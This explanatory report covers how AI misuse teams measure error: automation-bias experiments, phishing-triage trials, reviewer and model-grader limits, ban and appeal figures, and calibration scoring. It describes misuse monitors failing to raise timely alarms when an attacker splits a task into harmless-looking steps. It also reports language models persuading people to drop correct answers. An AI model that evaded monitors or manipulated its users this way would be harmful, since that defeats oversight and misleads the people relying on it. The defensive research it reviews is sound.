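Automation bias is accepting a machine's output despite having evidence that should have made one doubt it. In Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), 9,000 adults in nine countries decided whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's. They could change their answer after receiving advice said to come from an AI system or a human analyst. Automation bias varied with experience of AI in a pattern like the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject are overconfident.

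Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where people could check the AI's advice against the picture, cadets switched to a wrong answer the AI had suggested 3.9 percent of the time, compared with 9.0 percent for the survey group.

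Those percentages include rounds in which the advice was right. For wrong advice alone, the estimates were about 8 percent for cadets and 18 percent for the public, after adjusting for age, sex, practice scores and other factors. Military training may explain the difference, but the cadets also took the test three years after the public did, when more people had used AI. The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as well tested.

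Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 percent of rounds, which would make excessive distrust a much bigger problem than excessive trust. This figure looks too high because it seems to include rounds in which the cadet was already right and the AI agreed. Cadets who kept their answers in those rounds did not reject any advice. Each cadet did five easier rounds, and four of the nine kinds of round offered AI advice, so there should have been about 524 easier rounds with AI advice in total, close to the 516 counted in the paper.

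### Security analysts and a mistaken AI

The most relevant test of automation bias for misuse investigators is *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025). Bono asked 167 professional security analysts to each sort 25 emails that Microsoft employees had reported as suspicious. One group saw the verdicts and explanations of Microsoft's AI tool, and another worked without it. Bono planted two wrong verdicts in each analyst's queue, with one malicious email labeled harmless and one harmless email labeled malicious. The table shows how often the analysts themselves were right.

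| The tool's verdict | Analysts who saw it | Analysts without AI |
|---|---|---|
| "Malicious", correct | 88% | 82% |
| "Malicious", wrong | 46% | 52% |
| "Harmless", correct | 86% | 65% |
| "Harmless", wrong | 54% | 83% |

Analysts who saw the tool's verdicts missed 46 percent of the attack emails it had wrongly labeled "harmless", while analysts working alone missed 17 percent. Bono had told the first group that 95 percent of "harmless" verdicts were correct, so they had good reason to trust them. But the emails contained enough evidence for most analysts without the tool to recognize them as attacks.

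Part of the gap may come from the order of the emails. Analysts with the tool started with the emails it classified as malicious, so they may have relaxed by the time they reached the rest. The control group saw the emails in random order.

Hiding the verdicts would also cause more false alarms on harmless emails that the tool had judged correctly. Out of 1,000 such emails, analysts who saw the verdicts would wrongly flag about 140, and analysts who didn't would flag about 350. A company with thousands of alerts could easily lack the time to review the extra false alarms.

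Bono, who works for Microsoft, concludes that the tool should close the emails it considers harmless, since analysts tend to agree with it. Under that arrangement, analysts found 6.5 times as many attacks per minute, assuming the tool makes no mistakes. In a scenario where the tool caught 80 percent of attacks and 80 percent of its "malicious" verdicts were correct, they found 3.1 times as many.

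Closing those emails automatically may be sensible for phishing, where most missed attacks do limited damage. Automatically closing a case that might involve a planned killing is much riskier, because nobody would look at the account again.

### How many planted errors do reviewers catch?

Reviewing a draft is different from sorting emails, and the best experiments on it come from medicine. PCMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarizes a 2025 study by Biro and colleagues, in which 20 primary care physicians edited 18 AI-drafted replies to patients, four of which contained errors. According to the medical reference service epocrates, 13 to 15 of the 20 physicians failed to deal adequately with the errors.

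Other results are more encouraging. *For the record*, a review of AI note-taking in health care, cites a finding that clinicians' review reduced significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6 to 7.8 percent. In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, an audit of 50 AI drafts found one fabricated detail, a splint and dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six physicians removed it, and the least experienced left it in.

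Review probably works better when the reviewer already knows what the text should contain. A doctor can recognize a garbled version of their own dictation, but someone who approves a threat report without having worked on the case has to check it against the logs.

A second model cannot adequately replace that reviewer. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) tested eight ways of asking a model to check clinical notes against a transcript. The model scored each faulty note and its corrected version separately, and the researchers measured how often the faulty one scored worse, counting ties as half. It scored worse 79 to 94 percent of the time when something had been added or altered, but only 50 to 63 percent of the time when something was missing. Guessing would get 50 percent. Two more elaborate methods caught 25 and 37 percent of notes with omissions, while wrongly flagging 3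 and 6 percent of complete ones. In the physicians' study, people caught omissions about as often as other errors.

There is less research on how security analysts review AI drafts. In *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026), a study of 18 analysts and 50 real incidents, summaries written by a model alone often left out critical details or got facts wrong. Summaries that analysts and a model wrote together were easier to read and could save effort. Analysts' own accounts of their checking are weak evidence, since *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026), a study of security staff, warns that its participants may have overstated how thoroughly they validate a model's output.

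### What could explain the differences

How much models helped depended a good deal on the kind of task. They helped most when the answer was somewhere in the material and people could recognize it once they saw it. They helped less, or did harm, when people had to combine conflicting evidence. This pattern suggests that a model should help an investigator more with finding out when an account was active than with deciding who was behind it.

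Time pressure can make a language model's help more useful or less useful. The tool was valuable to the German soldiers because they could not have read 50 articles in half an hour, but the busy financial analysts didn't have time to digest what the tool gave them. A team under pressure should therefore ask a model for less material, with the source of each item, rather than for a fuller picture.

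The quality of the tool matters too, but a better tool does not remove automation bias. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review that found more of this bias when a machine was constantly accurate than when its accuracy varied. People have little reason to watch for errors they almost never see. As models improve, reviewers may catch a smaller share of the remaining errors, even as the total falls.

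The cadets resisted wrong advice much better than the security analysts did, possibly because the cadets had to commit to an answer before they saw the AI's. The analysts saw the AI's verdict along with the email. But the tasks and the people also differed, and neither experiment directly compared judging before seeing the AI's answer with judging after.

Answering first does not fully protect people either. In *Characterizing Rhetorical Misalignment in Decision-Making with Language Models* (2026), people answered a question, read a model's analysis and could then revise their answer. Their accuracy rose from 45.7 to 57.5 percent. But all except one of the models persuaded a notable number of people to abandon correct answers, sometimes by drawing attention to one striking detail or making a possible bad outcome more vivid. An investigator might likewise abandon a correct judgment after reading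 a model's paragraph about what a suspect could do if the company fails to act.

Investigators still have a good practical reason to write down their own judgment before seeing the model's. If an investigator estimates a 30 percent chance of state sponsorship and the model's estimate is 80, the disagreement shows where to look again. But if the investigator sees the 80 first and settles on 70, nobody can tell what they would have thought without it.

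Asking the model to withhold its answer worked less well in BIT's trial. A version that only encouraged people to reflect did not significantly reduce the sunk cost bias, and it reduced the bias about the driver's route less than direct advice did.

### Losing the skill to check

People who rely on a model may lose the skills they need to catch its errors. To look for lasting effects, BIT took the model away after a few minutes of use and gave everyone two new questions about sunk costs and decoys. The groups' answers did not differ significantly, so there was no evidence that using the model had taught people to avoid these biases or made them worse at avoiding them.

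A survey that took most people less than ten minutes can't show what happens to an investigator over a year. The risk probably depends on which work the model takes over. If Microsoft's tool closed every email it classified as harmless, analysts would rarely practice recognizing an attack that looks harmless, the skill they would need when the tool fails. New staff might never learn it. A team could guard against this by having analysts, especially those still learning, work some cases from start to finish without AI.

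### Does human approval make a result safe?

Many organizations require a person to approve an AI system's output. This is useful even if the person catches few errors, because someone is then responsible for the decision and can explain it to a banned user. But the evidence gives little reason to treat approval as proof that the output is accurate.

Suppose a draft report contains four false statements, and the reviewer catches 30 percent of such errors, about the share the physicians caught. On average, 2.8 false statements will remain when a person signs it, and the signature may lead readers to trust the report more than the review justifies.

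The rule also covers only the cases that reach a person. If a company requires human approval for every ban, reviewers can catch wrongful bans but not dangerous users whom the model clears. Even the check on bans may be weak. In Bono's trial, analysts who saw the tool's verdict agreed with it on 54 percent of the harmless emails it had wrongly flagged. Analysts without the tool flagged 48 percent of the same emails, so these were hard cases, and deference to the tool doesn't fully explain the errors.

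Reviewers are more likely to catch errors before approving a decision if they have seen the original evidence, have formed a view before reading the model's assessment, and have enough time to disagree. An investigator who has to approve sixty bans in an hour has one minute for each, which is too little time to check the evidence.

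## How can a team measure its own error rate?

Bono could count the security analysts' mistakes because every email in the trial had a known answer. Real investigations seldom end with a known answer. A team can still learn about its accuracy from appeals, victims, planted tests and second opinions, but each of these sources is biased in a different way.

### Why correct answers are scarce

A team will find it hard to check whether its bans were correct, because banned users rarely confess and their denials are weak evidence. It also never sees most of the cases it missed. For example, OpenAI found the Tumbler Ridge killer's second account only after the police released the killer's name.

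Reviewing unflagged accounts at random hardly helps a team find missed cases when misuse is rare. In the earlier example of a million accounts, the detector missed 5 malicious accounts among 989,906 unflagged ones. A team would have to review nearly 200,000 of those unflagged accounts to expect to find one.

Published attributions may be of limited use for checking a team's own, because there may be no second opinion on a given case. *The CTI Echo Chamber* (Suarez-Roman, Marciori and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 13,308 threat reports from two decades and found that security companies tend to report on different regions and industries, and that any two companies usually overlap very little in the hackers they track. Even when a second opinion exists, it may come from the same original source, though the study did not test this.

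Even checking whether two companies blame the same group can be hard, because they use different names. Roa, Suarez-Roman and Tapiador (2025), in *Hesperus is Phosphorus*, combined public lists of aliases covering 3,287 names. If one list equates name A with B and another equates B with C, their method puts all three in one cluster, so a single false match can merge two groups. The largest cluster had 520 names. Roa and colleagues found false matches in the lists and groupings that later evidence had overturned. For example, investigators once attributed all attacks with the Winnti malware to a single "Winnti Group", then learned that several groups used it.

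Research datasets can repeat the errors in published reports. For *APT-ClaritySet* (2025), a collection of malware labeled by hacking group, experts traced a sample of labels to the original reports and estimated that 96 percent were accurate. That estimate measures only how often the labels match the reports. *Identifying Authorship Style in Malicious Binaries* (2021) describes another collection whose makers did not explain how they labeled malware from 29 sources.

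The score also depends on what counts as a correct answer. In *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), the model Qwen3.6 named the right attacker in 32 percent of cases, but its score rose to 62 percent when naming a related group also counted as correct. Before seeing any results, a team should decide whether to accept related groups.

### Five partial substitutes

| Source of answers | Errors it can reveal | Main bias |
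|---|---|---|
| Successful appeals | Wrongful bans | Some innocent users never appeal, and the company judges its own decisions |
| Later indictments | Wrong attributions | Prosecutors charge people they can identify, and may rely on the company's own evidence |
| Victim confirmation | False claims that an attack succeeded | Some victims never notice a theft, and others have reason to deny it |
| Authorized tests planted among real cases | Missed misuse | Staff may recognize the tests, which include only attacks the planners thought of |
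| A second team that doesn't know the first one's conclusion | Judgments that depend on who makes them | Both teams may make the same mistake |

Indictments are especially unlikely to settle whether a government was responsible, since governments have little reason to prosecute hackers who work for them. An indictment is also only an accusation, so a conviction or a guilty plea is better evidence.

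Planted tests are the best way to measure missed cases, because the planners know how many cases there are to find. Volunteers could act out a fraud or an intrusion against the company's own computers. The planners must isolate these computers better than Anthropic did in its hacking tests.

The results will probably be too optimistic. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) points out that real attacks can be more inventive than those in a benchmark. Misuse is also much rarer in real use than in a test, which distorts any measure that depends on how common it is. The paper therefore measures the share of harmful conversations that a monitor catches while flagging fewer than 10 percent of benign ones.

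They also measure whether the alarm comes in time. In one example, an AI agent commits to sending a phishing email at message 25 and sends the stolen data to the attacker at message 68, so an alarm at message 71 comes too late. The best monitors distinguished harmful conversations from benign ones well, but all of them timed the alarm poorly when the attacker had split the task into harmless-looking steps. A team should likewise record how long it took to find each planted case.

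A second team can establish a minimum error rate. Suppose two teams separately decide whether each of 100 accounts was misused, and they disagree about 12. One team must be wrong about each of those 12, so their average error rate is at least 6 percent. The actual rate could be much higher, because this method doesn't detect accounts that both teams got wrong.

A team can save effort by checking only the judgments it needs. Google Cloud advises that smaller organizations focused on detecting and blocking attacks may never need more ambitious attribution, such as identifying a government. A team that only decides on bans could focus on appeals and planted tests.

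### What AI companies publish

Anthropic publishes totals for bans and appeals every six months. The earliest are in *Platform Security* (2025). The last two columns of the table are calculated from the published totals.

| Period | Bans | Appeals | Bans reversed | Share of appeals that succeeded | Reversals per 10,000 bans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4% | 14 |
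| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 3% | 14 |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3% | 12 |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 11% | 37 |

The rise in 2026 could mean that Anthropic made more mistakes, that it became more willing to correct them, or that it banned different kinds of users. The periods are also not fully comparable, because in its report for early 2025 Anthropic mentioned only violations of its Usage Policy, while the 2026 figures also cover its other terms and regional restrictions.

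These totals leave the number of wrongful bans very uncertain. Users did not appeal about 97 percent of the bans in early 2026. If all the unappealed bans were correct, and Anthropic decided every appeal correctly, there were 42,000 wrongful bans. If users who didn't appeal were innocent as often as those who did, there were about 1.2 million. The true number is probably between the two, since innocent users have more reason to appeal, but the totals don't show where.

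Anthropic does not break these figures down by type of misuse, so a reader can't tell how often it wrongly bans someone for hacking. It also gives no estimate of how many malicious users it misses. Both gaps remain in Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026). Its overview says that versions of Claude detect violations but gives no error rate for those models.

OpenAI publishes less about bans. Its *Trust & transparency* page lists 28 emergency government requests for user data in the first half of 2026, and more than 126,000 reports about child safety, but no totals for bans, appeals or reversals. *Transparency & content moderation* (2026) explains how to appeal but not how often appeals succeed. OpenAI reports some data on complaints under EU law, but its *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* warns that the data cover only users in the EU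 and may not be comparable with those of other services.

Pingoru's *OpenAI incident* (2026), a copy of OpenAI's status notice, reports that a fault in June 2026 mistakenly suspended some accounts. This gave OpenAI an unusual opportunity to test its appeals process. In *Account Deactivated*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a user called rvarella complained that an appeal against a ban from the same day had received an automated rejection. OpenAI's support staff confirmed the fault but said that a review had upheld this particular ban. Outsiders can't tell whether the user was innocent. But if OpenAI knows which accounts the fault affected, it can count how many of their owners appealed and how many of those appeals it rejected, which would show how often the process rejects appeals from innocent people.

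### Scoring probabilities

Once a team has some answers, it can calculate a Brier score for its stated probabilities, as Mandel did for the prediction market. Suppose a team makes ten judgments at 90 percent and seven prove true:

[7 × (0.9 − 1)² + 3 × (0.9 − 0)²] ÷ 10 = 0.25

If the team had said 70 percent each time, its score would have been 0.21, which is better because it is lower. Because the team was overconfident, it scored no better than if it had answered 50 percent every time.

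A calibration table shows where such errors occur. The team groups its judgments by stated probability and counts how many in each group came true. This invented example has 100 judgments:

| Stated probability | Judgments | Came true | Share true | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20 | 3 | 15% | 3–38% |
| 30% | 20 | 7 | 35% | 15–59% |
| 50% | 20 | 10 | 50% | 27–73% |
| 70% | 20 | 12 | 60% | 36–81% |
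| 90% | 20 | 15 | 75% | 51–91% |

The team seems overconfident, because its high probabilities were too high and its low ones too low. But every stated probability lies within its interval, so no single row is enough to prove it. Ten judgments would be even weaker evidence, since a perfectly calibrated team that made ten judgments at 90 percent would get seven or fewer right about 7 percent of the time. If only 70 of 100 such judgments came true, the interval would be 60 to 79 percent, which would be good evidence of overconfidence and a reason to recalibrate.

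These calculations assume independent judgments. Judgments about ten accounts from one campaign may all depend on the same mistaken assumption, so a team should count them as little more than one judgment.

Two teams can be equally well calibrated and still differ in how useful their estimates are. Suppose 70 of 100 suspicious accounts turn out to be malicious. Team A gives every account a 70 percent chance of being malicious. Team B gives 60 accounts a 90 percent chance, and 54 of them are malicious. It gives the other 40 a 40 percent chance, and 16 of them are malicious. Both teams are perfectly calibrated, but B's estimates are more useful because they separate the accounts that are more likely to be malicious from the rest. B therefore has a better Brier score, 0.15 compared with 0.21 for A, where lower is better.

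Teams with different cases should not compare their scores directly. If only 1 percent of accounts are malicious, someone who gives every account a 1 percent chance of being malicious scores about 0.01 without investigating anything. A team should therefore compare its score with the one it would have gotten by always stating the base rate.

### Well-made reports and correct reports

Since outcomes are scarce, US intelligence agencies also grade the quality of their reports. Evaluators grade a sample of each agency's reports on the nine standards of Directive 203 (National Intelligence University, 2024). In the official procedure, two raters agree on the grades and a third checks them (van Gelder, 2019).

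Even the standard called accuracy doesn't measure whether a judgment proved true. As van Gelder notes, its grades are "unclear", "conditioned" and "unconditioned", so a report that clearly blames the wrong government could get the top grade.

Single raters also often disagree. Fifteen people with experience of marking essays used a slightly shortened version of the official scale to grade 64 reports on invented intelligence problems. Researchers measured their agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is 1 if all differences in scores come from the reports and 0 if none do. It was 0.37 for a single rater, 0.61 for the average of three, and 0.90 for the average of all fifteen. Leaving out the standard on visual material raised the figure for three raters to 0.76. Some raters complained that the scale rewarded box-ticking, and one said that a report could score highly without answering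 the question.

In related experiments described in *ODNI as an analytic ombudsman*, training could substantially improve agreement, and even novices' grades matched experts' moderately well. The researchers left for later work the question of whether better-reasoned reports are more accurate.

It is harder to know how to apply the standards to a language model. In Air University's *Measuring LLM Compliance with Analytic Tradecraft Standards*, a US Air Force unit asks how to verify that models are objective, politically independent and faithful to their sources. Faithfulness is the easiest to check, because a person can look up each citation. Swapping the government named in the evidence, as suggested earlier for likelihood terms, could reveal political bias. A model could pass both tests and still draw the wrong conclusion.

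Models can also do some of the grading. Okada, Oba and Yanai (2026), in *LLMs, You Can Evaluate It!*, compared models' grades with those of security professionals on 755 items from 50 reports. With a detailed procedure, the correlation was about 0.6 for models such as GPT-4.1. A simple prompt produced grades that were too high. Grading one report cost about four cents and took just over three minutes. But 40 of the reports were real ones, all of which had concluded that the alert was harmless, and the researchers didn't test whether the models could recognize a wrong conclusion.

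A grader may also reward a report for looking complete. Kumar (2026), in *Looking Complete Is Not Being Grounded*, compared 121 disaster reports by humanitarian organizations with 261 that models wrote from Twitter posts. A judge model checked each report for 15 kinds of information, such as casualties and food supplies. For Cyclone Idai, the best set of model reports scored nearly the same as the professional reports (0.827 and 0.821). Yet across the three main disasters, the models' reports contained only 5 to 11 percent of the official figures published the same day. Most of those figures weren't in the posts, so a better model could not have found them there.

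Kumar also asked a model to rate the reports for general qualities such as usefulness and clarity. More complete reports tended to get higher ratings for one disaster and lower ratings for the other two, though none of the relationships was statistically significant. A misuse team could easily make the same mistake by asking a model whether a report is "good".

Using several models as graders doesn't solve the problem. *AgentStripes* (2026) treats agreement among judges from one model family as evidence of consistency, but consistency can't replace agreement with people. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of AI models, calls for developers to state whether they checked an automated grader against people and how well the two agreed. A misuse team could report the same information and keep the grades separate from its Brier scores.

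### A trial that companies could run

A randomized trial could test whether a different way of working makes investigators more accurate. Several AI companies could pool 60 closed cases whose outcomes they know from guilty pleas, victims' records or contracts for authorized tests. They could add exercises like those in *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations* (2026), in which researchers labeled the attacks in the logs. The set should include cases involving innocent users, resellers and stolen keys, and the organizers should tell everyone roughly how common misuse is in it.

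They would then randomly divide 60 investigators into three groups of 20:

1. **Usual practice.** Investigators work as they normally do, but have to state a probability.
2. **Hypothesis table.** They list the possible explanations and estimate how probable each piece of evidence would be under each one.
3. **Hypothesis table with a model.** They fill in the same table, then see a model's explanations and estimates and may revise their own.

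Each investigator would get 20 cases at random, and every group would have the same time limit. Comparing the second group with the first would show the effect of the table, and comparing the third with the second would show the effect of adding the model.

The main outcome would be the Brier score for judgments of whether the account holder had deliberately misused the service. The organizers would also record whether the correct explanation was on the investigator's list, how often judgments of 90 percent or more were wrong, how long each case took, and the quality of the report. If report quality improved but the Brier score didn't, the method would have improved the reports without making their judgments more accurate.

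Investigators would know which method they were using but not how the cases had ended. Someone outside the trial would remove the outcomes and any later news from the files. The model would have no web access, and the cases should be newer than its training data so that the data doesn't include the outcomes. Three people would grade each report without knowing which group it came from, and without seeing the table or any mention of the model.

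For an 80 percent chance of detecting an improvement in the Brier score from 0.25 to 0.20, each group needs roughly this many judgments:

16 × (standard deviation ÷ improvement)² = 16 × (0.25 ÷ 0.05)² = 400

Twenty investigators with 20 cases each would supply the 400 judgments. The standard deviation of 0.25 is a guess, so the team should check it with a small pilot. The formula also treats every judgment as independent, although one person's judgments tend to resemble one another. If their correlation is 0.05, the 400 judgments provide only as much information as about 205 independent ones, and the trial could reliably detect only improvements of about 0.07 or more. Recruiting more investigators would help more than giving each of them more cases.

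At an hour per case, each investigator would spend 20 hours on the trial. The trial would measure differences between the methods better than error rates in daily work, because cases with known outcomes are probably easier than the rest. A company that can't spare the time could randomly assign each new case to one of the three methods and score it once the correct answer is known, though it might take years to score enough cases.
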